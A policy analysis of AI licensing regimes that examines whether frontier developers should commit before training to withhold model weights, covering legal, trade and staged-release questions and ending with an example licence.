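*A Narrow Path* is a plan to prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) for 20 years, and then to build international institutions that keep AI under control. ControlAI, the campaign group behind it, proposes a national version for Britain in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Developers would need a licence for any training run above 10^25 computing operations, and applicants would have to present "detailed risk mitigation plans", including procedures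 for shutting down systems that pose unacceptable risks. Large data centers and developers who build applications on a licensed model would also need licences.

The British plan does not mention open weights, but it would be very hard to carry out if developers published them. Developers cannot shut down copies they do not control, and people who modify a downloaded model are unlikely to apply for a licence first. A regulator that took the shutdown condition literally would have to refuse training permission to anyone who intended to publish. It would be better to state this in the licence, because a developer might otherwise describe a shutdown procedure that covers only its own servers and release the weights a year later.

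*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations "must be approved and monitored by coalition authorities", and inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took about five times as much computing to train as the ban would allow. Nobody could train models at today's frontier under the treaty, so there would be no decision to make about publishing their weights.

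Scher and colleagues' reason for acting so early also applies to weights. They want to stop "before dangerous AI systems have been trained", because after that governments would have to control how people run the systems as well as how companies train them. The agreement would allow up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Llama 3.1 405B can run on eight high-end processors, so someone could run a published model of that size without inspectors noticing.

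Other plans require early permission but leave the decision on publication until late. AI:FAR's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* tells developers to "seek permission for developing a high risk model", for instance from a national regulator. It then takes them through training, specialization, pre-deployment checks and an "exclusivity period" before a stage called "public domain". Mark and Scher come closer to an early decision, writing that licensing would make developers present "a safety case for model release before development even commences". This safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, would cover hosted access as well as open weights, and they do not rule out the developer revising it later.

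### Secrecy in nuclear physics and biology

Governments have decided in advance whether scientists may publish, and nuclear research is the extreme case. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even outside government. Mark and Scher describe the one case in which a court directly addressed the rule. In 1979 the government obtained an order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject. The rule had been set in advance, but the government was trying to enforce it after the information had already spread.

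A late decision can also succeed. In February 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard withheld a paper he had already written, which indicated that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Szilard knew exactly what the result was and how much it mattered. However, he wanted to keep it secret, so nobody had to persuade him.

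President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in September 1985, makes classification the means of controlling the results of federally funded basic research. Agencies must decide whether to classify a project "prior to the award of a research grant, contract, or cooperative agreement". If they leave it unclassified, nobody may restrict how the scientists report their results, except where a statute provides for it. Agencies must also review existing grants periodically, so the first decision can change. The directive supports the view that researchers should know the terms before they start, but its default is publication, the opposite of a commitment to withhold.

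A dispute about bird flu research in 2011 and 2012 showed how little an agency can do if it has not decided at the start whether results can be published. Two groups with American funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The work was unclassified, and by the time the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed the two manuscripts, the scientists had sent them to journals and Fouchier had spoken about his results at a conference in Malta.

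In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The government could ask for this but had no ready way to compel it, and no working system for passing the details only to scientists who needed them. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favored publishing the papers in full. In March the board looked at revised manuscripts and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

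By the time the board dropped its refusal, it had learned more about the work. The revised papers explained the risks and benefits better, and Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air did not die of it. Supporters of early decisions can read the reversal as a late refusal that collapsed under pressure, but a late decision is also supposed to change in response to new information. The stronger evidence for deciding early is that too many people had already seen the work for partial secrecy to be practical, which left the board without a good middle course.

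The American government then shifted its review to the start of research. In March 2012 it told its agencies to look for dangerous projects among grant proposals as well as work in progress. In 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted special criteria for funding more H5N1 experiments of this type. In October 2014 the White House paused funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The department replaced the pause with a broader review of proposals in December 2017.

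One of the 2013 criteria required that the results could be expected to be "broadly shared" so that public health would benefit, and none required scientists to promise secrecy. The 2017 version required that scientists could be expected to communicate their results responsibly. In effect, officials were to refuse funding if they would not be content to see the results published. They had little choice, because a dangerous recipe has no equivalent of hosted access. An AI authority can allow hosted access to a model whose weights it would not want published, but it then needs a commitment to withhold them.

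The biological policy also shows the risk of relying on forecasts. Under the 2017 rules, a proposal went to the special panel only if officials reasonably expected it to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that might cause a pandemic. Very few proposals reached the panel. A wider policy, issued in May 2024, was to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered the White House science office to replace it within 120 days and paused federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in the meantime. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. Deciding at the beginning evidently does not protect a decision from politics, since a new government can rewrite the rules for every future grant.

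### Deciding without knowing what the model can do

The main objection to an early decision is that nobody can say in advance what a model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues, who favor very early controls, write that the field "lacks reliable methods to predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities". Z.ai was surprised by how fast the hacking ability of its own model, GLM-5.3, grew during post-training. If a company cannot foresee this while training its own model, an official reviewing an application before training is unlikely to.

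The best reply is that not knowing what a model will be able to do is a stronger reason against promising to publish its weights than against promising to withhold them. A developer that has promised to publish may have to release a very dangerous model. Withholding the weights of a harmless model is also a real loss to the public, but people can still use the model through hosted access. Özcan and colleagues object to treating openness as a goal in itself when nobody has shown that it is safe, and a promise to publish made before training is the clearest example of this.

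Still, a promise to withhold the weights protects only against the dangers of publishing them. Thieves may take the weights, customers may misuse the hosted service, and a few companies may end up controlling a technology that everyone needs. The promise also makes sense only for models with a substantial chance of being dangerous. In the worked example, publishing an untested model was better than hosting it if the chance of danger was below 6%. An authority that demanded the promise from every applicant would prevent the publication of many models below that threshold.

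It could instead ask for the promise only for the largest training runs, since computing power is one of the few things an application can state with some precision. A commenter on *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control*, a LessWrong forum post, gives a reason to prefer computing power even to tests. When Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, nobody could cheaply turn it into a model that reasons at length before it answers. By February 2025, 1,000 worked examples were enough. The commenter concludes that people should judge open weights by their training compute and by how well the model predicts text, because tests show only what users can get from a model today.

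This is perhaps the strongest argument for deciding early, because it gives reason to doubt that waiting brings the knowledge the authority needs. But computing power is a rough guide to a model's ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a fixed threshold would soon miss models as capable as the ones it was meant to catch. Test results that show a danger also remain useful, because a model that already helps people build weapons will not become safer once strangers can retrain it.

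An expiry date would make a commitment to withhold the weights less burdensome. Mark and Scher recommend licences that lapse unless the government renews them, and the commitment could likewise lapse after, say, five years, when better models would probably be common and defenders would have had time to prepare. The risk, as in the Llama example, is that the old weights might by then be capable of things that nobody had tested for. The authority would therefore have to retest the model, using the methods available then, before letting the commitment lapse.

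## The claim that binding commitments to withhold weights are discriminatory

A promise to withhold weights takes almost nothing from a company that sells hosted access and never meant to publish them, but it may put a company that depends on publishing its models out of business. The complaint that such promises discriminate against open developers is based on this difference, although the developers themselves have mostly described it in other terms.

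### What the objectors have written

More than 200 companies and organizations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. The signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. NVIDIA's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* has far fewer names, so the list seems to have grown after the letter first came out.

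The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", and they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". They grant that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They don't discuss licences for training runs or promises made before training, but they would presumably call a promise to withhold an untested model's weights premature.

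The August 2025 AI Frontiers essay argues that licensing, export controls and uncertain liability put open models "at a significant disadvantage", because closed developers control who uses their models and can comply more easily. One of its headings is "Precaution Disproportionately Chills Open Source".

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, received similar complaints when it asked the public about open weights in early 2024. It received 362 comments in all, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. Stability AI (2024), which publishes image and language models and sells services around them, warned in *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that requiring permission before development or release would have "a dramatic chilling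 effect on open innovation". Stanford HAI (2024), a comment by 21 researchers who signed in a personal capacity, asked officials to consider the "differential impact" of AI policy and to avoid "disproportionate burdens" on open developers.

The word "discrimination" does not appear in the July letter, the AI Frontiers essay or the Stanford comment. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz came closest to it. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, the firm told the NTIA to be wary of calls to treat open models differently from closed ones, especially when those calls come from AI companies that want to insulate themselves from competition.

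A rule can put people at a disadvantage without being discriminatory, if there is a good enough reason for it. An eyesight test for drivers is hard on people who see badly, but few would call it discriminatory. To prove discrimination, open developers would have to show that a rule treats them worse without such a reason, and whether they can depends on how the authority writes the licence.

### A condition that names open release

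A training licence might include the condition "The licensee shall never make the weights publicly available." This condition singles out publication, although it binds every licensee. Companies also change their minds about publishing. OpenAI hosts its best models but also published gpt-oss-120b, while Meta, which long championed open models, has suggested that it may keep its most advanced ones private. The condition would discriminate in the plainest sense if the authority imposed it only on companies that had published models before, or waived it for a favored company.

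The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) calls the distinction between open and closed models "somewhat arbitrary". Some cases do fall in between, such as a developer giving its weights to a few vetted partners, but the point at which anyone can download a model is quite clear.

Defenders of the condition reply that different risks justify different treatment, and AI Frontiers accepts much of the factual basis for this. The essay grants that, other things being equal, the open version of a model is easier to misuse and modify, and that the access limits and filters OpenAI and Anthropic use measurably reduce several kinds of risk. Those filters stay on the provider's computers when the weights are published, so an authority that approved a hosted model partly because of them would have no basis for approving publication of the same weights.

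This justifies treating publication differently but does not show how differently. If a model would be harmless without any safeguards, its approval never depended on them, so there is little reason to ban its publication. Stanford HAI therefore wanted officials to base rules on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools.

The evidence on danger has also changed since the objectors wrote. In August 2025, AI Frontiers could still argue that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Less than a year later, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had prompted a presidential order on frontier AI, and Z.ai had briefly held back one of its open models for the same reason. An authority now has a better case for naming open release in a licence, at least for the most capable models.

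### A neutral condition that publishers cannot meet

A licence can also exclude open models without mentioning them. For example, it might require that "the licensee shall monitor use of the model and cut off any user within 24 hours of an order." A company can meet this condition if it offers the model as a hosted service, but not if it publishes the weights.

Stability AI calls such rules "indirect interventions" and warns that they can appear neutral but still harm open developers. Such conditions are common in licensing proposals. The Center for AI Policy's draft law, for example, would have officials consider whether a developer can trace its system and shut it down. Techdirt alleges in the headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good".

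One can judge such a condition by asking what it is for and whether a publisher could achieve the same purpose another way. If the authority wants to stop people from using a model to make a virus, a developer might be able to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The authority could then require a result instead of a method: "The licensee shall show that users cannot get this help from the model as released, even if they retrain it." A hosted provider could point to its monitoring and its control over retraining, while a publisher would have to show that the model lacks the ability. That would usually be harder, but the extra difficulty would come from the extra risk of publishing the weights.

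Some aims can be met only by withholding weights. For example, a publisher cannot recall a model when someone discovers a serious flaw a year later, however carefully it prepared. If the authority thinks that recall is essential for a certain class of model, it should explicitly forbid publishing the weights of that class. Setting a condition that no publisher can meet has the same effect, but it hides the decision from developers who may want to challenge it and from judges who may have to review it.

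Stability AI would also divide the duties among companies. Whoever hosts a model for others can filter requests, even if someone else trained it, and social media platforms can look for harmful content. This partly answers the complaint, because an authority could require every large hosting company to monitor use. But that monitoring would miss people who run a model on their own machines, which serious criminals would have a reason to do.

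Neutral rules can also burden small developers, whether or not they publish their weights. Stability AI points to an early version of the European Union's AI Act, which would have required testing, record-keeping and registration for every model, even one that an independent researcher had only fine-tuned. An individual could not have met these requirements, though a large laboratory might have. Exempting small models and minor modifications solves most of this problem, but it does not resolve whether frontier weights should be released.

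### A condition that protects incumbents

The third complaint is that such commitments favour established companies. A licence might allow only companies with a hosted service and a permanent monitoring staff to train frontier models. This would shut out a new company that planned to publish its model and let others run it. Established companies already have such services, so they would have to do little to comply.

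The objectors' texts often express this suspicion. AI Frontiers notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for licensing. The Stanford comment warns that unequal burdens could amount to an industrial policy favoring a few closed developers. Companies that never apply for a licence could also be harmed. Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group's comment to the NTIA, pointed out that small firms depend heavily on free models they can adapt, so limits on those models could hurt them disproportionately.

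The objectors have commercial interests too. NVIDIA and AMD make chips that people need to run open models, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers to run them on. The Stanford researchers themselves doubt that open weights will do much to reduce concentration in computing and specialized hardware. OpenAI signed the July letter even though AI Frontiers lists it among the lobbyists for licensing, so a company's general position on openness is a poor guide to who would gain from a particular rule.

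A more useful test is whether the authority applies the same reasoning to incumbents. If it forbids publication because nobody can recall the copies, it should worry just as much about theft, since a thief who leaks a closed model's weights does the same damage. An authority that demanded a strict promise to withhold weights but accepted weak security would be protecting closed companies more than the public. Strict security and monitoring duties would cost the incumbents money and weaken the charge of favoritism.

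### What an early choice costs an open developer

The timing of the decision changes the size of the burden. Suppose training a model costs $60 million and publishing it would bring in $100 million through paid support and customization. The developer has no other way to earn money from it. In the earlier worked example, testers cleared 83 of 100 models.

| Rule | Open developer's average profit | Closed developer's profit |
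|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 40 | 40 |
| Publication only if the model passes the test | 23 | 40 |
| Promise to withhold before training | 0, because it does not train | 40 |

The closed developer in this table earns 100 from hosting and may keep hosting even if the model fails the test. The early promise costs the open developer 40 and the late decision costs it 17, so the early promise is a larger and more unequal burden. An open developer that could earn 70 by hosting its model instead would do better under both rules, making 10 after an early promise and about 35 under the late decision.

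On average, an open developer that knows the odds does at least as well under the late decision as under the early promise, because it can still train a model and keep it private, or not train at all. But if it goes ahead, it loses the whole 60 in 17 cases out of 100, and in nine of those 17 cases the model was safe. A large company can absorb that loss, but a small one may go bankrupt.

An early promise to withhold weights could help an open developer in one situation, where the authority considers a training run too dangerous to approve if the weights might still be published. The authority may then approve the run only if the developer makes the promise. This is useful only to a developer that can switch to hosting the model instead of publishing its weights.

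The objectors are right that an early binding choice burdens them more, and that it is made before anyone has evidence about the model. Whether this makes the choice unfair depends on how useful that evidence would be. If tests are good, the authority is sacrificing open developers' business for little gain in safety. If tests are poor and the possible loss is very large, waiting for "demonstrated harms", as the July signatories ask, could mean waiting for an irreversible disaster.

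Deciding after evaluation wouldn't satisfy all of the objectors. AI Frontiers would accept compulsory outside evaluation before release, "if necessary", and a documented release decision, but it wants regulators to treat openness as the default. Stability AI rejects licensing both before development and before release. The software company Databricks told the NTIA that open weights should be allowed even at the frontier.

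### Rules that favor open models

Several existing or recent rules treat open models better than closed ones. The European Union amended its AI Act late in the negotiations to exempt developers of "free and open-source" models from some duties. People who modify a model are responsible only for their modification. As Stability AI described the provisional text in 2024, the exemption does not cover models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations or others that officials consider a systemic risk. AI Frontiers calls this kind of threshold a "regulatory cliff". The exemption therefore mainly benefits smaller models, and a frontier developer has the same duties whether or not it publishes its weights.

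The United States went further in an export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models but let developers publish weights without one. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the Commerce Department said it did this because the economic and social benefits of open publication "currently outweigh the risks". The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that this also removed the export category that would have covered weights.

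*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, August 2026) reports that the Trump administration's new safety review for frontier models exempts American companies' open-weight models. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot check the exemption's scope or the reason for it. The review is officially voluntary, and the President's order of 2 June 2026 states that it does not authorize any mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution of new AI models". The Center for American Progress argues that the review is voluntary in name only, because the export-licence order against Anthropic came ten days after the President's order.

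If the report of the exemption is accurate, closed developers have the stronger complaint about unequal treatment. OpenAI had to wait almost two weeks for approval to offer GPT-5.6 widely. Under the reported exemption, an American company could publish a similar model's weights with no review, even though the release would be permanent. Under the theory of irreversible choice, publishing weights should get the stricter review.

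These examples show that the charge of discrimination is mostly about proposals, and that governments have so far been willing to give open models favorable treatment. They don't show that a future licensing authority would be fair to open developers.

### Whether weights are protected speech

In the United States, open developers could also argue that a ban on publishing weights violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or model weights count as speech.

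The argument usually starts from the case of Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley doctoral student who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s. The State Department refused him permission to share the program and a paper about it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts how a federal appeals court sided with Bernstein because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court expressly left out object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. It later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled first, so the decision is not binding. Other courts have still followed its reasoning on source code.

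Rozenshtein thinks that weights resemble object code, because a model is a list of billions of numbers in which even an expert cannot read a message. People can learn about a model by studying its weights, but he borrows an answer from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who points out that people can also learn how a padlock works by taking it apart, and that doesn't make padlocks speech. Rozenshtein allows for exceptions, such as when someone publishes weights to protest regulation or when a restriction stops people from using a model at all. He adds that most users run models through hosted services and don't need the weights.

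Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, disagrees, arguing that weights are data and that a language model's weights represent a huge collection of human speech selected by its makers. Courts protect editors who choose and arrange other people's words. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC, so the choice of training data expresses a point of view. He also argues that speech need not be readable in its raw form, since nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, likewise treats the selection of training data as protected editorial control and adds that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source.

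The argument about editors is strongest against a government that tells developers what their models may express. A commitment to withhold weights does not do that, because the developer can still train the model as it likes and offer its answers to everyone through hosted access. Paradis could answer that a law allowing people to read a newspaper only at the publisher's office would still restrict the press. Rozenshtein's position seems stronger for the weights themselves, but not strong enough for a legislature to rely on. He and two co-authors also accept in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that some laws on AI systems and their weights could be unconstitutional. Vagle (2026) considers the question open in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

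### Banning publication of something that does not exist yet

If weights are speech, a commitment to withhold them raises the problem of prior restraint, an official ban on communication before it happens. American courts distrust such bans more than punishment afterwards, and they have applied the doctrine to works that nobody has produced yet. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that barred a newspaper's publisher from issuing scandalous and defamatory papers in the future. An authority therefore could not avoid the doctrine by requiring the commitment before training.

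In its strictest form, the test would be almost impossible to pass. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, the decisive question was whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". No official could prove that releasing the weights of a model that hasn't been trained yet would cause such damage.

Mark and Scher expect courts to be more lenient with a licensing system if its procedures are fair. The outcome would then depend largely on whether the rule is based on the content of the speech. A content-neutral rule must be substantially related to an important public interest and leave other ways to communicate. A content-based rule must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is much harder to show.

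This distinction gives the early decision an advantage. A promise required of every developer above a certain amount of training compute doesn't depend on what the model outputs, and developers can still reach the public through hosted access. A refusal after testing may depend on whether the model produces instructions for a biological weapon, which looks more like a judgment about content. If a court did apply the stricter standard, though, the early promise would be harder to defend, because it would also stop the publication of harmless models, while a refusal after testing would affect only the models that had failed.

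The government might not need to prove that an attack is imminent. Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid an organization from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups because of a future danger. But in that case the government could name the groups and explain how such help might free up their resources. It could be less specific about the danger from a model that is only planned.

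A developer that signs a commitment has also consented to it, and courts sometimes enforce such agreements. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review before publishing them. He had taken a job that gave him access to secrets. A developer that cannot lawfully train a model without signing has less choice than he did, and American courts limit the government's power to require people to give up constitutional rights in exchange for a permit.

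A constitutional claim of discrimination would probably fail. Equal protection mainly guards against unequal treatment by race, sex and similar traits, and being an AI developer is not such a trait. Mark and Scher discuss one possible basis for a claim, a case from 2000 in which a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from a homeowner before connecting her to the water supply, although it had asked her neighbors for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court allowed her claim because the difference seemed irrational. An open developer could win on this ground if an authority treated it worse than a similar applicant for no reason. It would have little chance against a general rule on publication, because the permanence of publication is a rational basis for one. Mark and Scher advise regulators to record their reasons whenever they refuse some developers more often than others.

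### What trade law would ask of an international body

Trade law mainly forbids discrimination between countries. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements, a member may not treat one member's goods worse than another's, or imported goods worse than its own. Similar rules cover services, though members must treat foreign services as well as their own only in sectors they have agreed to open. It is unclear whether downloadable weights are a good, a service or neither.

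A developer could not use these rules to complain that an authority prefers hosting to publication, but its government might be able to if the burden fell mainly on that country's companies. China could try this argument, because Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Z.ai publish many of the leading open-weight models, while the leading closed models are American.

A dispute over cigarettes shows how such a case might be decided. The United States banned flavored cigarettes in 2009, including clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia. It exempted menthol cigarettes, which were mostly American. The law named no country, but the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against it in 2012 because menthol also makes smoking attractive to young people, so the health aim could not explain the exemption. By the same reasoning, a rule against publishing dangerous weights could be upheld even if it affected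 Chinese companies most, as long as it covered equally dangerous models from all other countries. An exemption for American open-weight models, like the one Hess reported, would be hard to defend if similar foreign models had to pass a mandatory review.

An earlier case supports licence conditions that require results instead of particular methods. The United States had banned shrimp from countries whose fishing fleets did not protect sea turtles in essentially the American way. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the aim but found the ban too rigid. The United States then agreed to accept other programs that were comparably effective, and the revised rule survived a challenge in 2001. An AI authority that insisted on monitoring would be imposing a similarly rigid rule if a foreign developer could prove that removing dangerous knowledge from a model worked as well.

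Governments can also invoke national security exceptions. A WTO panel decided in 2019 that it may review such claims, but the United States maintains that each country judges its own security interests. Enforcement is also weak, because the WTO's Appellate Body stopped hearing new appeals in December 2019.

An international licensing body would not be a WTO member, so these duties would fall on the governments that carried out its decisions. They could reduce the risk of disputes by writing into the founding treaty that licence conditions depend on a model's abilities and safeguards and apply equally to applicants from every country.

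## A provisional plan before training and a final decision after testing

An authority can base licence conditions on what a model is able to do only once the model exists, but some of the work that makes weights safer to publish has to happen during training. The authority can therefore decide twice. Before training, the developer declares how it intends to release the model, and the authority sets conditions to match. The weights stay private unless the authority approves publication after testers have evaluated the finished model.

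In its declaration, a developer can be more specific than "open" or "closed". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes several levels of access, including use through an app, access for other companies' software, fine-tuning on the provider's computers, and downloadable weights. A developer that declares downloadable weights would have to explain how it will choose its training data, and would accept tests that assume hostile users will retrain the model. For hosted access, the conditions would cover monitoring and security instead.

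*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* gives declarations a similar role. The developer's declared purpose for a system sets its minimum tier, and the system's demonstrated safety then sets the conditions of access. But a declared purpose is of limited use for published weights, because anyone who downloads them can use them for something else.

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes much the same sequence for frontier models in general. Regulators would first require a risk assessment before each large training run, and might later require developers to get their approval for the run. After independent tests of the trained model, regulators would decide at a "release gate" whether it could be deployed. If the results were not good enough, they could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. An international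 agency would harmonize the national systems, and countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Belfield's gate covers deployment of any kind, so an authority that adopted it would still need a separate gate for releasing weights.

### How American regulators licensed reactors

Nuclear regulation is a tested model for deciding twice. In 1956 a company applied to build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission let it build the reactor but not run it, although the commission's own safety advisers had been noncommittal at best. Three labor unions objected, and an appeals court agreed that the commission had to establish the reactor's safety before construction. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961).

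Under the law and its own rules, the commission could permit construction only if it had reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at that site without undue risk. To permit operation, it would have to make the stronger finding that the finished reactor adequately protected the public. The commission said the company had been "on notice since before the first shovel of dirt was moved" that its permit was provisional. The permit would expire if the company missed the completion date without good cause.

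A training licence could work the same way. The authority would ask before training whether a model of this kind, prepared as the developer describes, could plausibly be fit to publish, and decide after testing whether the trained model is. But the commission kept its power over the reactor after letting it run, while an AI authority has almost no power over weights once they are published. The AI authority should therefore demand a wider margin of safety at the second decision than a nuclear regulator needs.

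### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

Tse and colleagues' voluntary framework of November 2026 describes in some detail what each of the two reviews could examine. Z.ai wrote it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework leaves both judgements to the developer, but an authority could adopt most of it.

The review before development covers the choice of training data. Tse and colleagues consider filtering hazardous material out of that data one of the most durable defenses. The developer would also estimate the "anticipated safety gap", the difference between what the model could do with its safeguards intact and what it could do after someone removed them. This gap widens as models get larger, so a developer planning a very large model should base its decisions on the version without safeguards. The authority can ask for the estimate because the application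 states the planned size.

Before deployment, testers would try to find out how dangerous a modified version of the model could become. Ordinary tests, which question the model and read its answers, give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Tse and colleagues want testers to also tamper with the weights by retraining, editing, compressing or merging them, and auditors to have full access to the model's internals.

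The developer would then compare the model with what people can already use. A model more capable than the best closed models needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that equals them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs a simplified evaluation. If the developer later makes a material change to the data, the post-training, the model's tools or the form of release, it should test the affected parts again.

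The results put the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for copies that someone has maliciously retrained | Publish the weights, with documentation, and follow reports of their effects |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take extra measures | Release in stages or to restricted groups, for example through hosted access while it evaluates publication |
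| Red | The model crosses a red line, for instance in cyberattacks or biology | Suspend or postpone release until a new evaluation |

Tse and colleagues set the thresholds by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what its weights make possible, and how well society could cope. They argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. But they call for a "holistic judgment" and offer no formula for combining the four factors, and the detailed red lines are in a separate document. Tse and colleagues accept that two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. A licensing authority could not accept that much variation, because applicants need to know what they must pass.

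The fourth factor is especially difficult for an international authority. A model might be green in a country with strong cyber defenses and yellow in one without them, but the published weights would be available in both. The authority would have to either judge models by their risk to the less prepared countries, which could hold back many models, or help those countries prepare first.

### Widening access in stages

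Developers need a way to move models in the yellow zone toward publication or hold them back. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by the American company Thinking Machines, proposes widening access in stages. First, a small group of defenders gets hosted access to find and patch weaknesses. Vetted defenders can also fine-tune the model on the company's computers, for instance to build tools that detect attacks, while vetted safety researchers study its internals. The public then gets monitored access, so the company can see how people try to misuse the model while it can still stop them. The company releases the weights last, and only if the evidence supports doing so.

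Hosted fine-tuning is probably the most informative of these stages for a licensing authority. It lets outsiders do much of what they could do with a downloaded copy, but the provider can monitor them and revoke their access. It won't reveal everything, since a patient attacker who expects to get the weights in three months has little reason to experiment under observation.

Thinking Machines admits that it has not settled what evidence should justify the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the decision, which changes in a model's abilities or accessibility should stop the process, or how to measure whether society is ready. The company plans to publish more detailed criteria. Until someone does, a developer keen to release a model can treat a few months without incident as proof of safety, and a nervous authority can always ask for another stage.

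The company also sells hosted fine-tuning, so it gains from a plan that includes that service. Its experience so far comes from easier cases. It cleared its Inkling models for publication largely because they added little to the risk from open models already available.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to think about how long an early stage should last. In this model, giving selected defenders a head start helps only if they put protections in place before attackers obtain a comparable model elsewhere and before the weights come out. Suppose defenders finish at a rate of μ per year, attackers succeed at a rate of λ per year, and the head start lasts τ years. The chance that a typical defender finishes in time is

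μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's illustrative case, defenders need about five months on average and attackers a little over a year (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95). A two-week head start, the length Z.ai announced for GLM-5.3, would succeed about 9% of the time. A six-month head start would succeed about 60% of the time and a one-year head start 70%, but no head start could succeed more than 72% of the time. If defenders needed two years and attackers three months, a one-year head start would succeed only 11% of the time.

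Nobody has measured these rates well, so the percentages are not forecasts. They do suggest that an authority should check how many defenders have finished their work before it widens access, because the number of weeks that have passed is a poor guide to their progress. Commey also assumes that the developer publishes on the announced date, so nothing anyone learns during the defenders' head start can stop the release. A second decision would make it possible to stop the release because of what was learned in that time.

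### An example licence

The following terms would suit a developer that hopes to publish its model's weights.

| Term | Objection it meets |
|---|---|
| 1. The licensee intends to publish the weights and will follow the attached plan for training data and safeguards. | If the question comes up only at the end, nobody has prepared the model for publication |
| 2. The weights stay private unless the authority approves publication in writing. This licence gives no right to that approval. | Publication is permanent |
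| 3. The authority will decide by the tests and pass marks in the annex. | Officials may give way to pressure, or refuse for reasons that nobody could foresee |
| 4. The authority will answer within 90 days of receiving complete results. | Waiting deprives users of the model and can ruin a small developer |
| 5. If the authority refuses, it will name the tests that the model failed, and the licensee may appeal to a court. | Refusals may be arbitrary or favor established companies |
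| 6. The authority will reconsider a refusal after 12 months, or sooner if the licensee changes the model. | A provisional refusal may last forever |
| 7. Approval covers only the version that the authority tested. | Further training can add dangerous abilities |

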